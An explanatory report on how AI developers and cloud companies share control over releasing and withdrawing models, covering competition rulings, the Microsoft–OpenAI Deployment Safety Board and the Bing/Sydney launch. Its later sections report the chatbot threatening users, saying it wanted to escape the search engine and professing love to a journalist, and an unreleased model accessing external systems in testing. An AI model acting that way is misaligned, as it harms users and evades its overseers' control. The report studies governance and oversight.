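# Who Decides on Releasing and Withdrawing AI Models: Partnerships between AI Developers and Large Cloud Companies

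## How AI developers and cloud companies share a model

A company that trains a large AI model rarely owns all the computers it needs. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, both grew using computers rented from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud computing services, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These hyperscalers have also bought stakes in the developers, hold licences to their models and sell access to those models to their own customers. All three train their own models too, so they often compete with the developers they supply. Under these arrangements, the decision to release or withdraw a model may lie with the developer, with the cloud company, or with neither alone.

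### The four ties

Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes four ties that usually occur together: investment, computing power, a licence and resale.

Investment is the most obvious link between cloud companies and AI developers. By the staff's tally of public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by January 2025, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. In return, an investor gets a claim on future profits or revenue and often direct contact with the developer's management, but not necessarily voting rights. According to press reports, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes.

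Much of the money then returns to the investor as payment for computing power. Developers train models on specialised chips, in quantities that only a few suppliers can offer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion. Anthropic had committed to spending at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, a pattern that the FTC staff call circular spending. Leaving a supplier is hard because Amazon and Google rent out chips of their own design that no other cloud offers, and engineers often have to rewrite software before it will run on a different kind of chip.

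A licence lets the cloud company use the model, and sometimes the methods behind it, for its own purposes. Licences range from narrow to very broad. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the broad kind in November 2023 when he said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would "have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

Customers see these partnerships when cloud companies resell developers' models. Amazon sells access to models through its Bedrock service, Microsoft through its Azure cloud and Google through Vertex AI, so a business already on Azure can use an OpenAI model there without dealing with OpenAI. A cloud company can also resell a model without any other partnership with its developer. Microsoft counted nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue in mid-2024, far more than it has partners.

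The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, listed four parts of Amazon's deal with Anthropic in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024): a $4 billion investment, convertible into non-voting shares; computing power from Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business); a licence for Amazon to use Anthropic's models in its own services; and a long-term commitment to offer future models on Bedrock. The supply, licence and resale terms were all non-exclusive, and Anthropic had a parallel set of deals with Google.

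### One model, from training to a customer's question

Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on rented machines, many of them Amazon's. Training produces a set of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. During training, the cloud company may have no say in how the model behaves, but it controls how much computing hardware the developer gets and when. That control can matter a good deal to the developer's business. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA concluded that Microsoft's position as supplier had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some firms that used other clouds.

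Anthropic offers Claude directly through its own app and through an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. To sell Claude through Amazon Bedrock as well, Anthropic has to let another copy run in Amazon's cloud. Amazon is then a host, meaning the cloud company whose computers run a copy of the model for customers. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each developer, which the developer cannot access. Microsoft similarly hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment, where they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates.

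A cloud company that hosts a developer's model has direct control over whether its copy runs. If Anthropic switched off its own app and API, the copy on Amazon's Bedrock service would keep running until someone at Amazon stopped it. Amazon could also shut that copy down without Anthropic's help. Whether either company is allowed to take these steps depends on their contract.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, has used Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service in its contact centre. When a caller asks a question, DoorDash's software sends it to Bedrock, where a copy of Claude running on Amazon's machines produces the answer. Amazon does not pass the exchange on to Anthropic, so the job of spotting abuse falls largely on Amazon. Some developers set terms for this work. According to AWS's *Data retention*, they give Amazon access to a model only if Amazon's staff review what users send and receive.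 The rules can also differ between models on Bedrock. Under the policy in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon stores all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for OpenAI's models, with four exceptions, it stores only the traffic that an automatic filter has flagged.

### Release, downstream deployment and withdrawal

A model is released when its developer first makes it available to anyone outside the company. Downstream deployment comes later, when someone builds the existing model into another product or service, often a partner's. For example, Microsoft built large language models into its office software under the name Copilot, and Snap used OpenAI's API to build a chatbot, My AI, into its messaging app. OpenAI could cut Snap off directly, because Snap sends its requests to OpenAI. It could not cut off Copilot in the same way, because Microsoft hosts OpenAI's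 models itself.

Tests before a model's release are not enough to show that a later deployment is safe. A new product brings new users and may connect the model to data or instructions that the tests did not cover. Microsoft and OpenAI have said that they reviewed their most capable models both at release and at deployment, through a joint Deployment Safety Board.

Withdrawal means taking a model or feature out of use after release, temporarily or permanently. It seldom happens in a single step. A developer can close its own API while a cloud company continues to sell the model, and a product team can remove one feature while the underlying model keeps running for other users.

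### Who may decide, who can act, who acted

The release or withdrawal of a model raises three separate questions: who had the right to decide, who was technically able to act, and who acted. Contracts and company rules usually settle who had the right to decide. Technical ability depends on where the model's weights are stored and who runs the machines. Finding out who acted requires a record of the event, and because companies seldom publish one, researchers often have to rely on testimony, leaked documents and press reports.

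The right to withdraw a model and the ability to do so can belong to different companies. In an invented case, a developer called Alder trains a medical model, and a cloud company called Brook hosts a copy. Their contract gives Alder alone the right to withdraw the model. A pharmacy chain uses Brook's copy to run the chat assistant on its website, and one Friday evening the assistant starts recommending doses that are far too high. Alder's staff cannot reach the copy on Brook's machines. Brook's engineers could stop it in a minute, but they hold off because nobody at Alder has told them to. Meanwhile, a shift manager at the pharmacy takes down the chat window, which removes the assistant from that website but leaves the model answering all of Brook's other customers.

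### What competition authorities found about control

Competition authorities, unlike outside researchers, can legally require the companies to hand over documents. They used this power to investigate whether the partnerships might weaken competition, not whether any model was safe to release or who should stop an unsafe one. Their findings are still indirectly relevant, because influence over a company's commercial strategy can extend to what it launches and when.

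The FTC sent its orders to the five companies in January 2024 and collected material until that September. Among other things, it asked for evidence of each company's influence over its partner's decisions to launch products, discontinue them or grant access to them. The published findings are less detailed than this request, since the staff had to protect confidential information and often could not name the partnership they were describing. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could consult with or advise the developer. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024, and several agreements limited what a developer could offer to rival clouds. The staff noted that such rights varied in their terms and in how much they had been used, and did not assess whether anyone had broken the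 law.

In at least one partnership, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own API, so it could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's service. One cloud company listed simultaneous access to models and updates as its "core ask". A partner that was slow to get ready, or that wanted more time for tests, could in principle hold up the release everywhere, although this requirement does not give it a veto. The requirement may also put pressure on the cloud company, because insisting on having every model on the first day leaves it less time for its own safety checks.

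The CMA applied a narrower legal test. It can review a partnership as a merger only if two businesses have "ceased to be distinct" and the deal meets a size threshold. In the Anthropic cases, that threshold was UK turnover above £70 million for Anthropic, or a combined share of at least 25% in the supply of some good or service in the UK. The CMA explained in its Microsoft decision that two businesses can cease to be distinct without a takeover. The lowest level of control is material influence, the ability to sway a company's policy, meaning its strategy and market behaviour. De facto control is the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest, the highest level, is full legal control. A move from a lower level to a higher one can itself count as a merger.

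In its September 2024 decision on Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had control over Anthropic, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the CMA found no basis on which the two companies' combined share of supply reached 25%. Amazon did have the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and the CMA accepted that such rights could in principle contribute to material influence.

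Two months later, the CMA did reach a view on Google, finding that it had no material influence over Anthropic. *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives the reasons. Google's shares carried no votes, and it had no seat on Anthropic's board. It had consultation rights, but so did other investors, whose interests might not match Google's. Anthropic bought computing power from more than one supplier and sold its models through more than one channel, apparently by design. Officials who read the internal documents saw a great deal of contact between the companies, most of it technical. The supply, distribution and funding agreements also gave Google no means of influence, such as a right of consent over what Anthropic did.

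The CMA found Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harder to assess. It opened its investigation in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days with Microsoft's support. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to exert material influence over OpenAI since 2019. That was too long ago for the CMA to review, so the CMA had to determine whether Microsoft's influence had since risen to de facto control. The evidence was mixed. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it changed its account and gave examples of how Microsoft had influenced it, most of which the CMA removed from the published text. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had used its influence to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. But OpenAI chose which models to develop, found other large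 investors and, in January 2025, gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere.

In March 2025 the CMA found a "high degree of material influence" that fell short of control, so it had no jurisdiction. It noted that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. The legal line between influence and control is at best a rough guide to who can stop a model, because it concerns a company's commercial policy as a whole. A cloud company that has influence but not control may still hold a licence to a model, run a copy on its own machines and be able to switch that copy off.

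## The Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Two companies that each hold a usable copy of the same model could agree to decide together what happens to it. The joint Deployment Safety Board was meant to do this for Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' own descriptions of the board are a few paragraphs long and appear in documents that each wrote for the British government in 2023.

### Origin and remit

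Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas. On 26 October, Microsoft (2023) responded with *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* and OpenAI (2023) with *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. Microsoft advised reading the two together because its work on deployment built on OpenAI's work on developing the models.

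Microsoft dated the joint board's processes to 2021, two years after the partnership began. The companies expected to need a thorough review of safety and alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend) before release, though no law or outside commitment yet required one. The board seems to have had little to do at first. OpenAI called GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, the first deployment that qualified for review. Microsoft wrote that the companies had used the process for several frontier models, including GPT-4, but neither company named the others. Both statements can be true if the other models came after GPT-4, though Microsoft may have counted more loosely.

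A model needs a review once it exceeds a capability threshold, a level of ability that the two companies have agreed on. Neither company said where the thresholds lay when describing the board. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which OpenAI (2023) published that December for its own use, gives an idea of the form they could take, though the joint thresholds may have been quite different. In cybersecurity, it rates a model as a "medium" risk if the model speeds up attackers' key tasks by a set margin, for example more than twofold, and as a "high" risk if it can find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help.

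The companies review any model above the threshold before its first release or downstream deployment. Because the rule covers downstream deployment, it applies to Microsoft's products as well as OpenAI's. Microsoft would need a review before building a model into a search engine even if OpenAI had already put it into ChatGPT. Microsoft's wording does not specify whether every further product needs a review or only the first. It also does not specify whether a trial with a limited group of users counts as deployment, although Microsoft usually begins with such a trial and widens access in phases.

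OpenAI likened the board to a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties a company's further development or release of models to the results of safety tests. Like those policies, the board concentrated on the most capable systems and relied heavily on adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Its scope was narrower because it dealt only with deployment. OpenAI explicitly excluded earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model of a given scale or capability.

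### A model's path through the review

Suppose that in late 2023 OpenAI is training a new model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and both companies expect it to exceed the thresholds. The joint board has no role at this stage. OpenAI can halt the training itself, and Microsoft, which owns the machines, could in practice interrupt it too, whether or not the supply contract allowed it. In August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal test.

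Microsoft and OpenAI defined the thresholds together but did not say who judges whether a finished model exceeds them. If one company's staff judge that a model is below the thresholds, it never reaches the joint board, and nobody has to overrule the board.

Testimony from 2026 suggests that this weakness was more than theoretical. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified by video in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had falsely said OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. Such a claim would have made little sense unless people at OpenAI thought their own lawyers could grant an exemption, apparently without asking Microsoft.

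For a model above the threshold, the companies' teams write the documents that the board will review, which Microsoft called artefacts. These record how the companies identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. The teams draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook for AI systems, and on OpenAI's experience of building and deploying models. Where the companies think it appropriate, the documents also cover adversarial tests and evaluations by outsiders. Microsoft did not explain whether the companies produce joint or separate documents, or who decides that they are complete. Either company could presumably delay a model by not finishing its share.

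OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 show the sort of evidence that such papers might contain. Before the public release, specialists researched a set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to let someone acquire such a weapon, though it gave faster access to public information that was hard to find. Outside cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources without human help, and found them ineffective.

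Someone still has to interpret results like these and decide whether saving a would-be weapon maker several hours is tolerable. The companies had set up the joint board to make that kind of judgement.

The board's review is the only step at which people from both companies could stop a model together. It includes what Microsoft called capability discovery, which means finding out what the model can do. Microsoft wrote that the board reviews models, while OpenAI wrote that it "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold".

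Even if the Deployment Safety Board approves a release, OpenAI may still decide against it. According to a safety update (OpenAI, 2024), by May 2024 an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's capabilities and made recommendations, the company's leaders made the final decision, and OpenAI's directors oversaw the process. The directors' Safety and Security Committee, formed the same month, can delay a release until OpenAI has resolved the safety concerns.

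A delay of this kind keeps the model out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. Its effect on Microsoft is less certain, because Microsoft may already have the model. OpenAI told the British government that Microsoft was the only outside party to which it distributed the weights of its most powerful models. Microsoft's engineers could run a model that OpenAI had decided to hold back, whether or not the contract allowed it.

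### Microsoft's own review and its Responsible AI Council

After the joint board examines a model, and before Microsoft puts it into a product, Microsoft alone reviews how the model behaves inside that particular service, where engineers can add safeguards and measure their effect. In its submission, Microsoft gives the example of Bing Chat, the chat feature it added to its search engine. It first tested the underlying model with OpenAI, then ran many rounds of tests on the application before a limited preview. Its safeguards included filtering harmful output, linking answers to their sources and capping the number of exchanges in a session to keep conversations from drifting. Microsoft does not mention the joint board in this account of the launch, although it lists GPT-4, the model behind Bing Chat, among those the board had reviewed.

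According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the product team does the first analysis for the product review. Senior experts then check it and may add recommendations or requirements before launch. When they find gaps, they work out further safeguards with the team and its leaders.

One example is Copilot Studio, which customers use to build their own chat assistants. Its engineers worried that the assistants would give answers with no basis in the source material. They adjusted the assistants' standing instructions, and the pass rate on questions within an assistant's subject rose from 88.6% to 95.7%. Microsoft's examples are all of products that later launched, so they show reviewers improving products but reveal little about how often, if ever, reviewers refuse one.

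Projects with serious consequences for people go through an additional check, the Sensitive Uses programme, which Microsoft established in 2017. Employees must report a project if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Specialists then set requirements for the project. They received 300 cases in 2023, nearly 70% of which concerned generative AI.

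The Responsible AI Council is the most senior executive forum for these matters. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the council. Its members include the executives accountable for responsible AI in each division and people from research, engineering and policy. A committee of Microsoft's directors oversees the whole programme, and the Office of Responsible AI manages much of the daily work, including the Sensitive Uses reviews.

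In its 2023 submission, Microsoft described the council as a place where leaders "confront difficult questions". According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the council meets quarterly to oversee progress across the company. That schedule is better suited to setting policy and settling disputes than to approving individual launches, though its leaders could presumably act between meetings. The council is also internal to Microsoft, so its decisions would bind Microsoft's staff but nobody at OpenAI.

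Microsoft also tests OpenAI's models as their cloud host. Its AI Red Team, a central group independent of the product teams, carried out 67 operations in 2024, covering every flagship OpenAI model that Microsoft added to Azure. Unless its contract with OpenAI obliged it to offer a model, Microsoft could keep the model off Azure if the testers found a serious problem, even if the joint board had approved it. OpenAI could still sell the model through its own API.

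Neither company mentions the joint board when describing what happens after launch. Microsoft requires its product teams to collect feedback and address problems as they arise, and response specialists coordinate the work on serious incidents. Microsoft's 2024 report also lists technical ways to roll back an application. OpenAI monitors its own services for misuse. Each company can therefore withdraw the copy that it runs. OpenAI described the board's remit as "deployment decisions", which might include decisions to stop deploying a model, but neither company described a procedure for that.

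### Members, votes and refusals

In describing the joint board, neither company named its members or said how many seats each side had or whether anyone chaired it. Smith and Scott's positions on the Responsible AI Council are not evidence that either sat on the joint board.

The board's voting rule could matter as much as its membership. If the board had three members from each company and they split evenly over a new model, a unanimity rule would block deployment, and it would give either company a veto. Under a simple majority rule, a tie would block the model if the companies needed the board's approval to deploy, but not if they could proceed unless the board objected. If the chair had a casting vote, the company that supplied the chair would decide. OpenAI's word "approves" fits best with a board whose consent the companies need, but it does not specify how many members must consent.

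It is harder to judge whether a refusal would bind Microsoft. OpenAI's phrase "either party" includes Microsoft, so it appears to mean that Microsoft needed the board's approval to deploy a model above the threshold. OpenAI used the phrase in a formal statement to a government, on the same day that Microsoft made its own statement. But Microsoft did not repeat the claim in its description. In its 2024 report, Microsoft wrote that its latest agreement with OpenAI, from January 2023, allowed both companies to "independently commercialize" any advanced technology that OpenAI developed.

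These statements are compatible, because a company may have the right to sell a product without its partner's commercial consent and still have promised to put it through a safety review first. If the promise was part of the contract, OpenAI could have tried to enforce it. If it was only a shared practice, Microsoft could have decided whether to comply with a refusal. In either case, Microsoft had the weights, so the board had no technical means of stopping a release.

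### Joint board or OpenAI's board

Press accounts of the 2026 trial have confused whose board it was, one of the few points on which the two companies' submissions agree. Peters wrote of "the company's deployment safety board", meaning OpenAI's. The news aggregator NeuronFeed used the same wording in *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, which summarises evidence from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it. In both articles the phrase is the writer's own, and the witnesses may have put it differently.

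The companies' submissions are better evidence on this point because both came from parties to the arrangement while it was in use. Both describe the board as joint. People at OpenAI may still have thought of the board as their own, since it was one of the steps their models had to pass.

If the board belonged to OpenAI alone, Microsoft went ahead in India without a partner's safety check, but if the board was joint, the missing check was one that Microsoft had helped to design and in which its own staff took part.

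### The board after 2023

In October 2023, OpenAI described its Preparedness Framework as an addition to its existing safety work, which included the joint board. It said that it would use lessons from the board's review of GPT-4 in designing the framework, and warned that the roles of the board and the framework might change.

Unlike the board, the framework that followed in December also covered model development. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk after safety measures was "medium" or lower, and could continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI listed five main elements of the framework, including the new Safety Advisory Group, and none was a joint body with Microsoft.

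Microsoft published its first transparency report the following May and did not mention the joint board in it. A passage on the collaboration with OpenAI lists OpenAI's alignment research, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard as the foundations of safe deployment. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, but the entry for that year in the report's timeline of Microsoft's responsible AI work is the release of a software dashboard.

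OpenAI also left the board out of the ten safety practices it published for the AI Seoul Summit that month. They mention Microsoft only as a partner in exposing misuse of OpenAI's models by state actors. The tenth practice includes the sentence "Company leadership makes the final decisions". Taken literally, this rules out a binding refusal by a board on which Microsoft sits. But the passage summarizes OpenAI's internal structure, so OpenAI may have had no reason to mention a partner's approval.

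OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which the company prepared for the Paris summit that February, also does not mention the board. In a later version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

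One likely reason for these omissions is that governments had begun to ask each company for its own safety framework, and a company accounting for its own conduct has little reason to describe a body it shares with a partner. In May 2024 Microsoft, OpenAI and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which each promised to publish such a framework. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) traces its origin to those commitments and has a chapter on deployment decisions and oversight. OpenAI (2026) announced a framework of the same name in May 2026 to explain how its practices fitted new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

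The companies' updates from 2024 and February 2025 that omit the board do not state that it had ended. The board may have lapsed, or it may have kept reviewing models without publicity while each company described only its own procedures. The trial testimony does not settle which happened, because it concerned events in 2022 and 2023.

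## GPT-4 in Bing: the 2022 test in India and the 2023 launch

The public first used GPT-4 through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Microsoft tested an early version on Bing users in India in 2022, by most accounts without the joint board's approval. In February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI announced the model, Microsoft launched a Bing chat feature that also ran on an early GPT-4. Microsoft could do both because it already had a copy of the weights. People at OpenAI reportedly had misgivings about the launch, and perhaps about the test as well, but they had few ways to act on them.

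### A chatbot called Sydney

Microsoft was testing chatbots in India well before it had GPT-4. In February 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, using "earlier models". The feature's code name was Sydney. Mikhail Parakhin, who then ran Bing at Microsoft, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*, Indonesia was one of the other markets.

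On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" had become abusive. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot insisted that nobody would listen. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) takes its title from one of the chatbot's replies. At the time, few people had used a chatbot that could hold a fluent conversation.

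Almost nobody noticed the post until the following February, when Bing's new chat feature was making headlines for similar behaviour. Mollman credits Ben Schmidt, a data researcher, with finding it. Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* credits the blogger René Walter and then Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who often criticises the AI industry. Semafor reported that Parakhin, who had claimed "literally zero negative feedback of this type", eventually conceded that some complaints seemed to have slipped past his team.

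The complaint from India is good evidence that Microsoft had a warning about Sydney eleven weeks before the launch, but it is only suggestive evidence that GPT-4 was misbehaving. Microsoft has not said which model answered this user. GPT-4 is plausible because OpenAI had finished training it in August 2022, and the chatbot's tone in the complaint is very close to what users met in February 2023. But Microsoft had also used the name Sydney for older models, and companies testing a new model often give it to only some users.

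Microsoft's early statements did not make clear whether it had tested GPT-4 in India as well as earlier models. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* reports that when reporters asked about the Indian users in February 2023, the company replied that Sydney was an old code name. That was true, and the statement about earlier models presumably was too, but neither ruled out a later test with GPT-4. Microsoft did not mention such a test, and it had not yet confirmed which model the new Bing was using.

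### How the missing approval came out

On 4 June 2024, The New York Times reported that a group of current and former OpenAI employees were accusing the company of recklessness. One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told the newspaper that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said others had told him that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He also said that the board then learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop Microsoft from going further.

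Kokotajlo was openly passing on what colleagues had told him, and the evidence for his account looked weak at the time. Platformer noted in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that this was his only specific complaint in the article, that it depended on what "some employees believed", and that Microsoft denied it.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied to the Times that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

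Microsoft later withdrew the denial and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India. It must have done so within about two months of the Times article, because in August 2024 two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote in a letter to Altman about OpenAI's treatment of safety and whistleblowers that Microsoft had at first denied the testing "before reversing course". The Indian newspaper Madhyamam, in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), puts the confirmation after 7 April 2026, when The New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman. That is well over a year too late. Madhyamam may have first learned of the reversal from The New Yorker and assumed it was recent.

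Microsoft's reversal made Kokotajlo's account much more credible. He had heard from colleagues that the test involved an OpenAI model, the point Microsoft had denied most flatly, and he turned out to be right. That is some reason to trust what the same colleagues told him about the missing approval, which Microsoft's revised account did not clearly settle. Warren and Trahan treated the missing approval as established, but they relied on press reports and had no evidence of their own.

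### "The breach"

The New Yorker's investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It reports that an employee took Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released a model there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned this during the many hours of briefing she had just attended. The commentator thezvi quotes the passage in *OpenAI #16*, along with a remark by Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

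The employee's use of the word "breach" shows that at least one person at OpenAI thought Microsoft was required to get the joint board's approval. This is better evidence of how the rule worked in practice than either company's brief public description, but one employee's understanding doesn't establish what the contract required.

The magazine describes the model as an early version of ChatGPT, while Microsoft, Kokotajlo, and Warren and Trahan all refer to GPT-4. The magazine was probably simplifying for general readers. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product, ran on an older model when it came out, and was never part of Bing.

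McCauley has since testified under oath, but apparently not about her corridor conversation with the employee. The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI saw parts of her video deposition on 7 May 2026. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported what she said about dishonesty and about directors who could not trust what their chief executive told them, but its report does not mention India. The story of the conversation therefore comes from a journalist's account, based on people who were in a position to know.

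Rosie Campbell testified in court on the same day. She had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, most recently in a team that studied how ready the company and the world were for much more capable systems, and she left after the company dissolved that team at the end of 2024. According to NeuronFeed's summary, she said that Microsoft went ahead in India before the board's evaluation. This is the only sworn account of the India test among those described here. It seems to have been a small part of her testimony, since Piedmont Exedra's report leaves it out, as does the Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, which mentions only in general terms that witnesses described launches without proper safety reviews.

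Musk's lawyers had called Campbell, and her evidence helped their case, but she also testified that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Neither her account nor Kokotajlo's shows how they learned about the test in India, and they may well have heard about it from the same colleagues. If so, their accounts would be weaker support than if each of them had seen the paperwork.

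Microsoft has admitted that the test took place. Evidence that it lacked approval comes from one sworn witness, one whistleblower and a magazine investigation. Microsoft originally said that no OpenAI model was involved, which would have made approval irrelevant, but it has since abandoned that position.

### Did OpenAI object, and who there knew?

Madhyamam's summary of The New Yorker's findings includes the further claim that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded anyway. If this is true, Microsoft did not keep the test secret from OpenAI, and OpenAI's members on the joint board could have demanded a review before any user in India saw the model.

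The claim is hard to accept, because the same Madhyamam article reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know of the test. Both statements could be true if the advice came from engineers who did not tell their superiors, but that would be an odd way for one company to advise another about a secret model. Kokotajlo said the board found out afterwards, from reports of strange behaviour. A simpler explanation is that someone merged two episodes. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that OpenAI urged caution before the worldwide launch of the new Bing, and a summary written three years later could easily have linked that warning to the India test.

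The statement about OpenAI's leadership is also too broad. The New Yorker faults Altman for neglecting to tell the directors about the test, which makes sense only if he knew of it by the time of that meeting. He may have learned of it only after it had started. The employees who spoke of a breach certainly knew. OpenAI's directors seem to have known least, although they had the authority to question Altman about the test and, if necessary, dismiss him. They did dismiss him for a few days in November 2023, and some of them felt he had left them uninformed about several matters, including the India test.

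### The launch of February 2023

Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of users, with wider access to follow. Two weeks earlier it had announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. ChatGPT had become very popular over the winter, and some people at Microsoft reportedly resented it for overshadowing their own product.

Four months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to go slowly. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, OpenAI was concerned that an early, unfinished model would give "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Business Standard and other outlets carried the same story, but they were all repeating the Journal, so they don't independently confirm it. The Journal's report does fit with what happened next and with the state of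 the model. Accounts differ about how much safety training this version of GPT-4 had received, but OpenAI kept working on its own version until March.

If OpenAI's staff thought the model was unready, the joint board was where the company could have tried to block the launch rather than only warn against it, since OpenAI later described the board as approving deployments by either party. Nobody has reported that OpenAI's members voted against the launch, or that there was a vote. They may have raised their doubts and been overruled, or approved the model and left the speed of the launch to Microsoft, which owned Bing.

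Within days, users published conversations in which the chatbot quarrelled with them, threatened them or claimed to be conscious. One person who asked for showing times of the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* got the reply that it was not out yet because the year was still 2022, followed by a demand for an apology. The most famous conversation was with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times. Over about two hours, the chatbot produced messages saying that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it was in love with him and that he was not happily married. The newspaper ran the story on its front page.

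Microsoft gave its first public explanation in a blog post on 15 February. The company admitted that it had not fully envisioned people using Bing for what it called "social entertainment", and described this as new technology finding a market. This description plays down Bing's declaration of love to a journalist. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Parakhin's statement that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year, since people chat idly with chatbots whenever they can, and Microsoft's test users in India and Indonesia probably did too.

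### Microsoft's repair

The company also explained that long conversations can confuse the model about which question it is answering. The model retains nothing between messages. Each time the user writes something, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, with the product team's standing instructions at the top, and the model produces a plausible continuation of that text. The instructions make up most of the text after two messages but only a small fraction after fifty. If the rest is a quarrel or a flirtation that the user has been encouraging, the model is likely to continue it.

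If that is the fault, the easiest fix is to keep conversations short, and Microsoft did this on 17 February, ten days after the launch. It limited users to five exchanges a session, after which they had to start a new conversation, and 50 a day. Microsoft took other measures too, and Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot now declined questions it would have answered a week earlier, including technical ones about how it worked, with the line "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". Microsoft relaxed the limits over the following months, eventually to 30 exchanges a session and 300 a day.

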